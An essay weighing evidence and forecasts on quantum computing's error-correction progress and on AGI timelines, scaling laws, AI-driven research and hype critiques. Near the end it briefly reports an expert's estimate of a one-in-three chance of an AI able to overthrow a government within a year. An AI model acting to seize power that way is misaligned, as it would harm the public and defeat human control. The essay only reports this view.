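An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a weighted combination of both. A well-chosen series of operations makes the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up, but programmers know how to arrange this only for certain problems. In 1994 the American mathematician Peter Shor showed how to do it for factoring large numbers, which would make it possible to break RSA, a widely used form of encryption.

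### Why doubt was reasonable

Qubits lose their state when they interact with their surroundings. On Willow, a Google chip, a typical qubit keeps its state for about 85 millionths of a second, according to *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Even good machines also get about one in a thousand two-qubit operations wrong. Breaking RSA would take billions of operations, but at that error rate, a program with 1,000 has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and one with 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

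Ordinary computers can guard against errors by keeping copies of data, but quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. In 1996 the French physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond argued that large-scale quantum computing would remain a dream. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, wanted papers on the subject to carry a disclaimer that the scheme "probably will not work".

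Shor had already found a way around the copying problem in 1995. In a simplified version, a machine spreads one qubit's state over three qubits so that all three match. It can then check whether neighbours match without measuring whether each is 0 or 1. If the first and second differ but the second and third match, the first has flipped, and the machine flips it back. A full code also has to catch phase errors, which change how the 0 and 1 parts combine. Physicists call the protected unit of information a logical qubit and the qubits that store it physical qubits.

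The checks can fail too, so it wasn't obvious that adding them would help. In the late 1990s, several groups proved the threshold theorem, which shows that a larger code makes the logical qubit more reliable if physical qubits fail less often than a certain threshold. A large enough code can then make errors as rare as needed. Above the threshold, encoding becomes "self defeating", as *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) puts it, because the extra parts add errors faster than the code removes them.

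The theorem showed that noise alone did not rule out quantum computing, so critics had to argue that noise in real machines would stay above the threshold or break the theorem's assumptions, for instance by striking many distant qubits at once. Most researchers came to treat the remaining problem as engineering. For the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid and checks small groups of neighbours, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.7–1.1% per operation, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026).

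### The scaling rule and Google's Willow chip

The size of a code is its distance, *d*, which is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can corrupt the logical qubit without any check noticing. A surface code of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. If *p* is the physical error rate and *t* is the threshold, the logical error per round of checks follows approximately

logical error ∝ (*p*/*t*)^((*d* + 1)/2)

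Each time the code distance rises by two, the exponent rises by one, so the logical error rate is divided by *t*/*p*, the ratio of the threshold to the physical error rate. A ratio above 1 means the machine is below the threshold.

Google's team compared codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on its Willow chip and found that the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two. At distance 7, the logical qubit had an error in 0.143% of its 1.1-microsecond cycles and lasted 2.4 times as long as the chip's best physical qubit. The table extends that result to larger codes, assuming the factor stays the same.

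| Distance | Physical qubits | Chance of an error per cycle | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97 | 1 in 700 | 0.8 milliseconds |
| 17 | 577 | 1 in 31,000 | 35 milliseconds |
| 27 | 1,457 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 51 | 5,201 | 1 in 13 billion | 4 hours |

A single logical qubit needs a code distance of 27, or 1,457 physical qubits, to get below one error in a million, and it would still fail every second or two. Better qubits help much more than extra ones. Halving the physical error rate would cut the logical error rate at distance 27 by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000.

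The distance-51 estimate is too hopeful for the chips of 2024. To look for rare faults, Google's team ran a simpler code that catches either bit flips or phase errors, but not both. Over 20 billion cycles, or five and a half hours, they saw six large bursts of errors, each affecting about 30 neighbouring qubits. They did not know the cause. The bursts came about once an hour, too often for a logical qubit meant to last four hours.

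### Results since Willow

Google has since reduced the surface-code error on a Willow processor to 0.077% per cycle, partly by using reinforcement learning to adjust the controls while the machine runs (*Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025)). Another team, using an array of up to 448 atoms, also measured a factor of 2.14, though over only four rounds (*Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025)).

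The largest improvement came from Quantinuum, a British-American company whose Helios machine suspends 98 charged atoms in electric fields (Vicinanza, 2026, *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal*). In October 2026, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues) reported that errors on Helios fell about twelvefold with each step in code distance, to about five per million rounds at distance 7. If the factor held, a distance-9 code with about 121 qubits would bring the error rate below one in a million, which takes 1,457 qubits on Willow.

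That error rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true figure could easily be half or twice as large. Helios is also slow, taking milliseconds for each round of checks. If each round took five milliseconds, a calculation needing a billion rounds would last nearly two months, compared with about 20 minutes at Google's speed.

Outside researchers, most of them at an American national laboratory, have tested an IBM chip through the cloud. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (Kan, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) reports that enlarging the code suppressed one kind of error by a factor of 1.68 and the other by 1.85. The researchers had searched the chip for a good place to put the code, and they enlarged the code in only one direction. In runs of up to 150 rounds, the larger code's advantage weakened, and errors were correlated over many rounds.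 The chip was below the threshold in short tests, but a funder would want to know why the advantage fades in longer ones.

Most of these experiments only stored information, and computing with it is harder. In simulations in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), logical gates on such a chip came close to break-even, and larger codes clearly helped once physical errors were half as frequent. Lavasani and colleagues did run logical gates, and larger codes helped there too, but an ordinary computer can easily simulate the kind they ran. The other gates a quantum computer needs depend on specially prepared "magic states", which could have consumed up to 95% of a machine's resources. On Willow, Google tested a way to make these states with fewer resources (*Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025)), and EconoTimes' *Google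 says quantum technique cuts errors roughly 40-fold on Willow* reports that the method reduced errors in the states by a factor of about 40.

### Kalai and Dyakonov

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, accepts quantum mechanics and the threshold theorem but doubts that anyone can meet the theorem's conditions. He argues that small quantum machines without error correction, at a constant noise rate, have so little computing power that ordinary computers can simulate them. Making a good error-correcting code is harder than beating an ordinary computer at some artificial task, so he argues that machines this weak can't produce one. He concluded that engineers would fail to reduce noise enough. He also expected errors in entangled qubits, whose states are linked, to occur together, which is the pattern codes handle worst.

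Kalai had good reason to distrust claims that quantum computers had beaten ordinary ones. In 2019 Google said that its 53-qubit chip had completed a sampling task in 200 seconds that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. By 2022 a Chinese team had done the task in about 15 hours with 512 graphics processors. Kalai and two statisticians also examined Google's data and questioned how Google had calibrated the chip and predicted its accuracy.

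On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a 70-qubit experiment and declared the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". Such claims had long been open to doubt because nobody could check the output of a circuit too hard to simulate. The experiment addressed this with a method described in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), which certified that the machine's state matched the intended one with a fidelity of at least 0.349, where 1 is perfect. But the qubits in the first circuit formed a line, which allowed a shortcut, and researchers soon calculated the exact probabilities of all its samples on ordinary computers, according to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026). The fidelity certificate still holds, but it doesn't measure how hard the circuit is to simulate.

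Kalai's prediction about error correction has held up less well. He expected good quantum error-correcting codes to be unachievable, yet logical errors have fallen as code distance increased on superconducting chips, neutral atoms and trapped ions. Google estimated that correlated errors made up 17% of the error budget on one of its chips, but Lavasani and colleagues found significant correlations only within a round or between neighbouring rounds. So far the correlations look more like faults in particular machines than a law of nature, although nobody has tested a machine with thousands of qubits. When Google published its Willow results in December 2024, Kalai urged caution about its claims and suggested that flawed methods might explain some of them. That objection has weakened since other groups began reporting the same kind of scaling.

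Mikhail Dyakonov, a physicist at the University of Montpellier, noted in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰⁰, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. He answered "No, never" to the question of whether anyone could learn to control so many continuous quantities. He added that the threshold theorem assumes ideal conditions that a laboratory can only approximate, and that theorists had not said how closely a machine must meet them.

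The usual reply is that nobody has to control those numbers one by one. A thousand tossed coins also have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, but nobody has to set each probability separately to toss them. An error-correcting machine makes a limited set of yes-or-no checks, and the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to the number of qubits. The experiments support this reply at the scales tested, because enlarging a code reduced errors, which would not happen if control became hopeless as the state grew more complex.

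Dyakonov's forecast has held up better than his argument. In 2019 he wrote that there would never be a quantum computer, though there might be expensive special-purpose devices, and he made the same case in a short book in 2020. Nobody has yet built a machine that is worth its cost. But his forecast gives no date or error rate, so only a finished quantum computer could refute it. Kalai's forecast was more useful to funders because small experiments could provide evidence against it.

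### Microsoft's Majorana qubits

Microsoft chose a type of qubit that would need less error correction. It would store information in Majorana zero modes, states that should form at the two ends of a very thin superconducting wire. Each pair of states would hold the information jointly, so a disturbance at one end should not destroy it. It is difficult to show that the states exist because ordinary defects can produce similar signals.

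In 2018 a team led by Leo Kouwenhoven, who worked for Microsoft in Delft, reported in *Nature* that the conductance of such a wire had settled at exactly the value theory predicted. A Microsoft manager said that year that the company would have a commercial quantum computer within five years. The physicists Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik later obtained the raw data and found that the team had left out measurements that did not fit. The team retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour". Independent experts found no intent to deceive and thought the researchers had been caught up in the excitement.

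Microsoft tried again in February 2025 with a chip called Majorana 1, which it said carried eight qubits of this type, known as topological qubits. The company predicted a useful machine in "years, not decades". The accompanying *Nature* paper described a way to read out a device, but the journal's editors stated in the published review file that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes". Someone who read only the press release could have thought that the journal had endorsed the qubit. Microsoft replied that it had submitted the paper a year earlier and had made progress since.

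Microsoft's later evidence has not established that its device contains Majorana modes or that they protect information. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued in 2025 that the test Microsoft used to identify suitable wires could produce different results for the same device, depending on how much data the analyst included. Microsoft disputed this. That July, the company published both of the basic measurements a topological qubit needs. One kind of state lasted 12.4 thousandths of a second, but the other lasted only 14.5 millionths, and measurements of it were wrong about 16% of the time.

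### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA placed Microsoft in the last phase of a pilot programme in early 2025, while physicists were still arguing about the public evidence. The agency had expanded the pilot into the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative the year before. The initiative aims to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose computing value exceeds its cost. Joe Altepeter, who managed the initiative, said in DARPA (2025) that his team would "separate hype from reality".

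| Stage | What the company provides | Maximum award | Companies on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (six months) | A concept for a whole useful machine | $1 million | Google, Quandela |
| B (one year) | A development plan, its risks, and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million | Nord Quantique, Photonic, Quantinuum, Quantum Motion, QuEra, Silicon Quantum Computing, Xanadu |
| C | Designs and hardware for a government team to test | $300 million | Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM, IonQ, Microsoft, PsiQuantum |

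DARPA chose 18 companies for Stage A in April 2025. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) named 11 that had advanced to Stage B by November. Four of those joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum in Stage C in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*). According to IBM (2026), independent experts in Stage C measure the hardware and examine the engineering and overall design.

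This is a better way of judging feasibility than most in the earlier cases. A company has to describe the complete machine and name the weakest parts of its plan, which private fusion companies rarely have to do. It can also show trade secrets to experts without revealing them to rivals. DARPA says that several, one or none of the companies may succeed. Because they aren't competing for a fixed number of places, they have less reason to promise more than their rivals.

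The public can see which stage of DARPA's assessment each company has reached, but not why. Quantinuum has the strongest published error-correction result and is still in Stage B, while Microsoft, whose qubit many physicists doubt, is in Stage C. DARPA may know things that outsiders don't. The stages are also not a ranking, because the companies entered at different times and DARPA judges plans for whole machines. Outsiders can't tell which of these explains the difference. The US government has also offered PsiQuantum a conditional $150 million loan, which gives it a financial interest in one of the companies it is assessing.

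DARPA estimates that at least one company is "more likely than not" to succeed by 2033, partly because the companies face different obstacles. If the six in Stage C had independent chances, each would need only about an 11% chance for the odds of at least one success to pass 50%. Their chances are not fully independent, because all six need patient investors and enough valuable problems that a quantum computer solves better than an ordinary one. Even so, DARPA's estimate is compatible with each company being unlikely to succeed.

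### Share prices, encryption and enthusiasm

Investors have reacted strongly to much weaker evidence than DARPA's. On 7 January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts that 15 years was probably too early for very useful quantum computers and 30 probably too late, and that many people would believe 20. The next day shares in the quantum companies IonQ and Rigetti fell by 39% and 45%, although nobody had published a new experiment. Rigetti's shares had risen more than tenfold in the previous three months, so buyers had been betting on an early date, and one well-known person's guess was enough to change their expectations. In March Huang held an event at which quantum executives explained why he was wrong, and by June he was saying that the technology was reaching an inflection point.

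Estimates of what it would take to break RSA have changed for better reasons. They are for a key of about 2,048 bits, the common length.

| Year | Physical qubits needed | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1 billion | Early surface-code designs |
| 2019 | 20 million, for 8 hours | Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå made the arithmetic more efficient |
| 2025 | Under 1 million, for less than a week | Gidney found ways to store idle qubits more densely and simplify the arithmetic |
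| 2026 | Under 100,000 | The start-up Iceberg Quantum replaced the surface code with denser codes |

Gidney's two estimates assume the same hardware, with one error in a thousand operations, so the twentyfold saving in qubits came from theory, although the calculation would take longer. Iceberg's codes need connections between distant qubits, which many chips lack, so its estimate moves some of the difficulty from the number of qubits to the wiring. Willow, by comparison, has 105 qubits. None of these estimates gives a date, but they show that a forecaster who watches only the hardware could miss much of the progress.

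Governments are already preparing for quantum computers that could break current encryption. In 2024 the US standards agency published encryption methods designed to resist them, and it has proposed withdrawing RSA by 2035. This precaution makes sense even if a code-breaking machine is unlikely to appear soon, because a spy can record messages now and decrypt them decades later. However, *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* cites a 2025 argument that fear of broken encryption could steer funding towards defences against it and away from other uses.

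Physicists contribute to the hype themselves. In *Hype in Science Communication* (2023), a study of scientists' attitudes, one scientist said that colleagues are "much more pessimistic" among themselves than with outsiders. According to this scientist, they might say in private that something will take 20 years instead of five, then become more optimistic when somebody asks about quantum computing. This fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, at least for insiders.

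The evidence on outsiders is mixed. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* describes an analysis of 501 TEDx talks on quantum subjects, only 4% of which gave a balanced account of benefits and risks. But in its own interviews with 12 non-experts, including policymakers, funders and journalists, most views were fairly nuanced, which conflicts with the trough. The sample is too small to overturn the idea, and several people were recruited through the researchers' contacts. The interviewees may also have heard enough inflated claims by now to discount them.

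Enthusiasm for quantum computing still far exceeded its results in October 2026. *A ChatGPT Moment on Steroids* (Greenwald, 2026) reports that quantum shares had fallen sharply, yet analysts at Bank of America compared the technology to the discovery of fire and thought commercial use had come much closer. The same month, Nir Minerbi, chief executive of Classiq, a quantum software company that Intel was buying, said in *Twenty Years of Promising Millions of Qubits* (Blizovsky, 2026) that the challenge had moved from science to engineering. He also said that quantum computing brings no practical commercial value to anyone today.

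## Artificial general intelligence: from fringe goal to the plan of an industry

AGI has no published threshold like the one for quantum error correction, and people still disagree about what would count as achieving it. The founders of AI wanted machines with general intelligence. After the AI winters, researchers found it safer to promise narrower results, such as a better speech recogniser. In the early 2000s few academics would name general intelligence as their goal, but twenty years later it was the stated aim of several of the world's best-funded companies.

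### How the goal became respectable

Mark Gubrud, an American researcher, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and war, but the phrase didn't catch on. It became the label of a small movement after Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a 2007 book. They wanted to distinguish their goal from "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task. An annual conference began the next year, on the margins of the field.

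Shane Legg, who belonged to this circle, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year he put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, an estimate he repeated in 2023. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* dates the term's move into the mainstream to 2018, when OpenAI declared that its mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, the largest funding round by a private technology company until then.

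OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also used a financial definition, under which a system counts as AGI once it generates at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet only one of these definitions, because a narrow product could earn that much and a general machine could lose money.

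### The scaling argument

Much of the case for spending so heavily came from a few graphs. A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. They score it by its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the words that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power, *C*:

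loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Using ten times the computing power cuts a language model's loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. The returns are poor but predictable, so a company can estimate a model's loss before it buys the chips. Funders of long-horizon technologies have rarely had forecasts this exact. OpenAI later predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

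In 2022 DeepMind researchers corrected the formula, showing that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A model with 70 billion adjustable numbers beat one with 280 billion after being trained on more text with the same amount of computation. The researchers also added to the formula a minimum loss that no model could get below, because text is not perfectly predictable.

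As a feasibility judgement, the scaling argument is strong in some respects but incomplete. Human brains already show that general intelligence is physically possible. The scaling curves offered a route and an estimate of the resources each step would require. But nobody has worked out how low the loss must fall before a model can do a person's job, whereas fusion researchers can calculate the triple product they need. The curves also don't predict a date, which depends on how much money, hardware and data companies can find.

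Later progress came partly from other methods. Engineers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. They also let models work through a problem at length before answering, and gave them software tools so that they could act as agents. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts these as three of the four drivers of recent progress, alongside the original kind of training. So the people who bet on scaling were right to expect large gains, but they could not have predicted from the 2020 curves alone how those gains would come.

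A different graph bears more directly on jobs. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, measures how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that a model can complete. In 2025 this length, called the time horizon, was doubling about every seven months. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk for young researchers, extended the trend and projected that the horizon would reach a full day's work, at a 50% success rate, in early 2027. No theory explains why the trend should continue at the same rate, and small changes in that rate would greatly change the forecast. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

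### What the experts expected

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of specialists when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Their survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), gives 2040 as the median year for a 50% chance. The median was also 2040 among people who attended AGI conferences, only eight to ten years earlier than among a group at a philosophy conference and members of a Greek AI association. The mean was 2081 because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 and a few very late answers pulled it up.

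Later surveys were larger and asked different questions.

| Survey | Respondents | What AI would have to do | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups of specialists | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task, better than people | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task, better than people | 2047 |
| 2023 | The same researchers | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2116 |
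| 2026 | A standing panel of experts | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if it happens this century |

The researchers' median forecast for when machines could outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But their median was 69 years later when the question asked about occupations instead of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, suggests that the later date also reflects the time needed to put AI to use. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey asked when jobs would be automatable, not when employers would automate them. A machine that outperforms people at every task should be able to do every job, so the gap suggests that many respondents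 had no settled forecast and that the wording of the question influenced their answers.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a median date of 2050, but that date is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the two answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

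In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. This is good evidence that the field as a whole did not share the companies' confidence. It is less useful as a forecast, because one respondent might use "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and another a 30% chance. The question also wasn't about dates. Even if the respondents were right about the approaches of 2025, AGI could still arrive soon if companies kept adding new ones.

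Short-range forecasts are easier to check, and experts have often underestimated AI's capabilities in them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though only on the problems from a single quarter. In spring 2026, the institute's panel expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

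### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. In it, a company automates its programming, then its research, and by the end of 2027 has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The scenario's many numbers made it unusually easy to check.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. They had predicted a score of 85% on one programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. They also admitted that a graph published with the scenario contained an error.

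Their expected dates have moved in both directions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence | During 2027, in the scenario |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI matters more to a company than all its programmers | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | AI matters more to a company than all its researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
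| November 2026 | The same | Probably 2027 (all the forecasters) |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought the date forward in April, mainly because time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate. By August they trusted this measure less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what time horizon would let a company do without its programmers, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers' work.

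The November change came mostly from a METR report. After three months inside Anthropic, METR's researchers estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the original scenario. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large speed-up by then had been less than 4%.

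Because the group publishes its numbers, outsiders can see that its model's predictions were far off. Few forecasters of fusion or quantum computing have allowed this kind of check. But a forecast date that moves from 2027 to 2029 and back within twenty months does not rest on firm evidence. METR's researchers estimated the speed-up at only one company, and would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expects fast progress, but puts the chance of AI taking over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he worries that some people are overreacting, and complains that others needed METR to tell them what the companies had been reporting for months.

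### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provided the most dramatic evidence of what AI could do, and some of the hardest to dismiss, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and in early 2026 they were solving open problems that perhaps no one had seriously attempted.

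That autumn, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million reward. Months earlier, Sarma and colleagues had reported that experts were split on whether AI would do this by 2040.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude. The maintainers of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, certified the proof the next day. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists another result from the same week. Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs, five hours apart, of VP versus VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture about how hard certain algebraic calculations are.

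The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that mathematics is more than proof. He sees very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this, but answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. The results refute the idea that current methods can only rearrange what people have already worked out. But models can practise proofs against a reliable score because proofs can be checked automatically, and much human work can't be checked that way.

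### Can AI speed up its own development?

The results in mathematics helped change the mind of Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limited their usefulness, and in early 2026 would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

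Patel argues that AI research suits current models even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works, and it can find out by trying the method. Companies already rely heavily on AI for their research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

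Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo traced most of their disagreement to whether AI can keep improving AI quickly without a matching increase in chips and data. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

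A simplified calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose AIs do all the research, and each time they double the software's efficiency, the company can run twice as many of them on the same chips. Each doubling is harder than the last, because the AIs find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder.

| Work needed for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for the first three doublings | Time for five doublings |
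|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months | 18 months |
| 2 times | 6, 6 and 6 months | 30 months |
| 2.5 times | 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months | 49 months |

If each improvement doubles the number of researchers, progress accelerates as long as the next improvement takes less than twice as much work. If it takes more than twice as much, each improvement takes longer than the one before. Nobody knows how quickly the work grows, and the rate could change along the way. The calculation is also too optimistic because it ignores experiments, which need computing power that does not double along with the researchers.

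Some people who take steep trends seriously also doubt such a feedback loop. Naam, who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did, makes the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). A forecast of 2040 no longer implies that little will happen soon. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

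The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply. They regard AI as a "normal technology" that, like electricity, changes society over decades because people and organisations adapt slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also think a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027* is hard to find.

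In a more recent note, Narayanan replied to people who saw the start of an intelligence explosion in Anthropic's figures. A year earlier, many had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that somebody can specify, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to define but essential. People would then limit the pace even if AI did 100% of the specified tasks. He also warns that individual scientists have been growing more productive for decades while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed.

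METR's report is some evidence against this view, since it estimated how fast the company was progressing and not just how busy its staff were. But according to Patel, the report covers well-scoped tasks, where Narayanan would expect AI to do best. His prediction could fail within a few years if companies automate nearly all their research tasks and progress then jumps. That would show that the people working between those tasks were not the bottleneck he thinks they are.

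### The charge that AGI talk is hype

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI attracts a special kind of hype that lasts longer than usual because its promises are too vast and distant for anyone to check. AGI is always close enough to justify urgent investment but far enough away that its promoters need not deliver yet. The vagueness of the term also helps the hype last, since almost no disappointment can disprove a promise without a fixed meaning. The paper cites OpenAI's Sam Altman, who spoke in September 2024 of superintelligence in "a few thousand days" and said the next January that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

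The paper's criticism of the definitions is fair, but its claim that the horizon is "ever-receding" has held up less well. The predicted dates for fusion power receded for decades, while most predicted dates for AGI have moved closer. The paper also says that changes in timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but it relies on companies' public statements and does not test this against other explanations, such as improvements in AI models.

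A related charge is that people who warn about AI help to promote it. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's claims at face value and spreads them by warning about them. For example, someone who warns that a product will soon control everyone's mind advertises its power. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) argues that alarm makes a promise popular just as enthusiasm does, and that popularity attracts backers, which might explain how such warnings help the company. Audétat notes that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's 1923 predictions about genetics owe much of their fame to *Brave New World*, the novel in which Aldous Huxley mocked them.

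Audétat also gives an example that points the other way. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel about a war with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it, and it encouraged him to keep working on the subject and to warn that the Nazis might build such a bomb first. The novel was fiction but the danger was real, which shows that a warning can promote a technology and still be correct.

Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, argued in her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that short timelines bring money and attention to the people who announce them, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Some also said they couldn't share their evidence because it might help others build AGI sooner, so nobody could check the claim. Taylor was right to object to the secrecy, though the METR report partly answers her because outsiders went into a company to look. She is also right about the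 incentives, but an incentive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false, any more than Smalley's incentive made his false.

The charge fits some people better than others. When Altman warned the US Senate about AI in 2023, he was running the leading company, and another of his ventures, Worldcoin, was offering identity checks for a world full of AI. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, said in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that there was a one in three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year. Speaking for himself, he urged the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their secrets, which is unlikely to help them sell more of the product. Kokotajlo's and Christiano's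 conduct suggests that they mean what they say, although they could still be wrong.

### Who was too optimistic?

Past forecasts are a better test than anyone's motives. Todd scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders expected progress slightly too soon, and interpreting their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. Todd helped to found an organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, so he may welcome this result, but he counts his own forecasts among those that underestimated progress.

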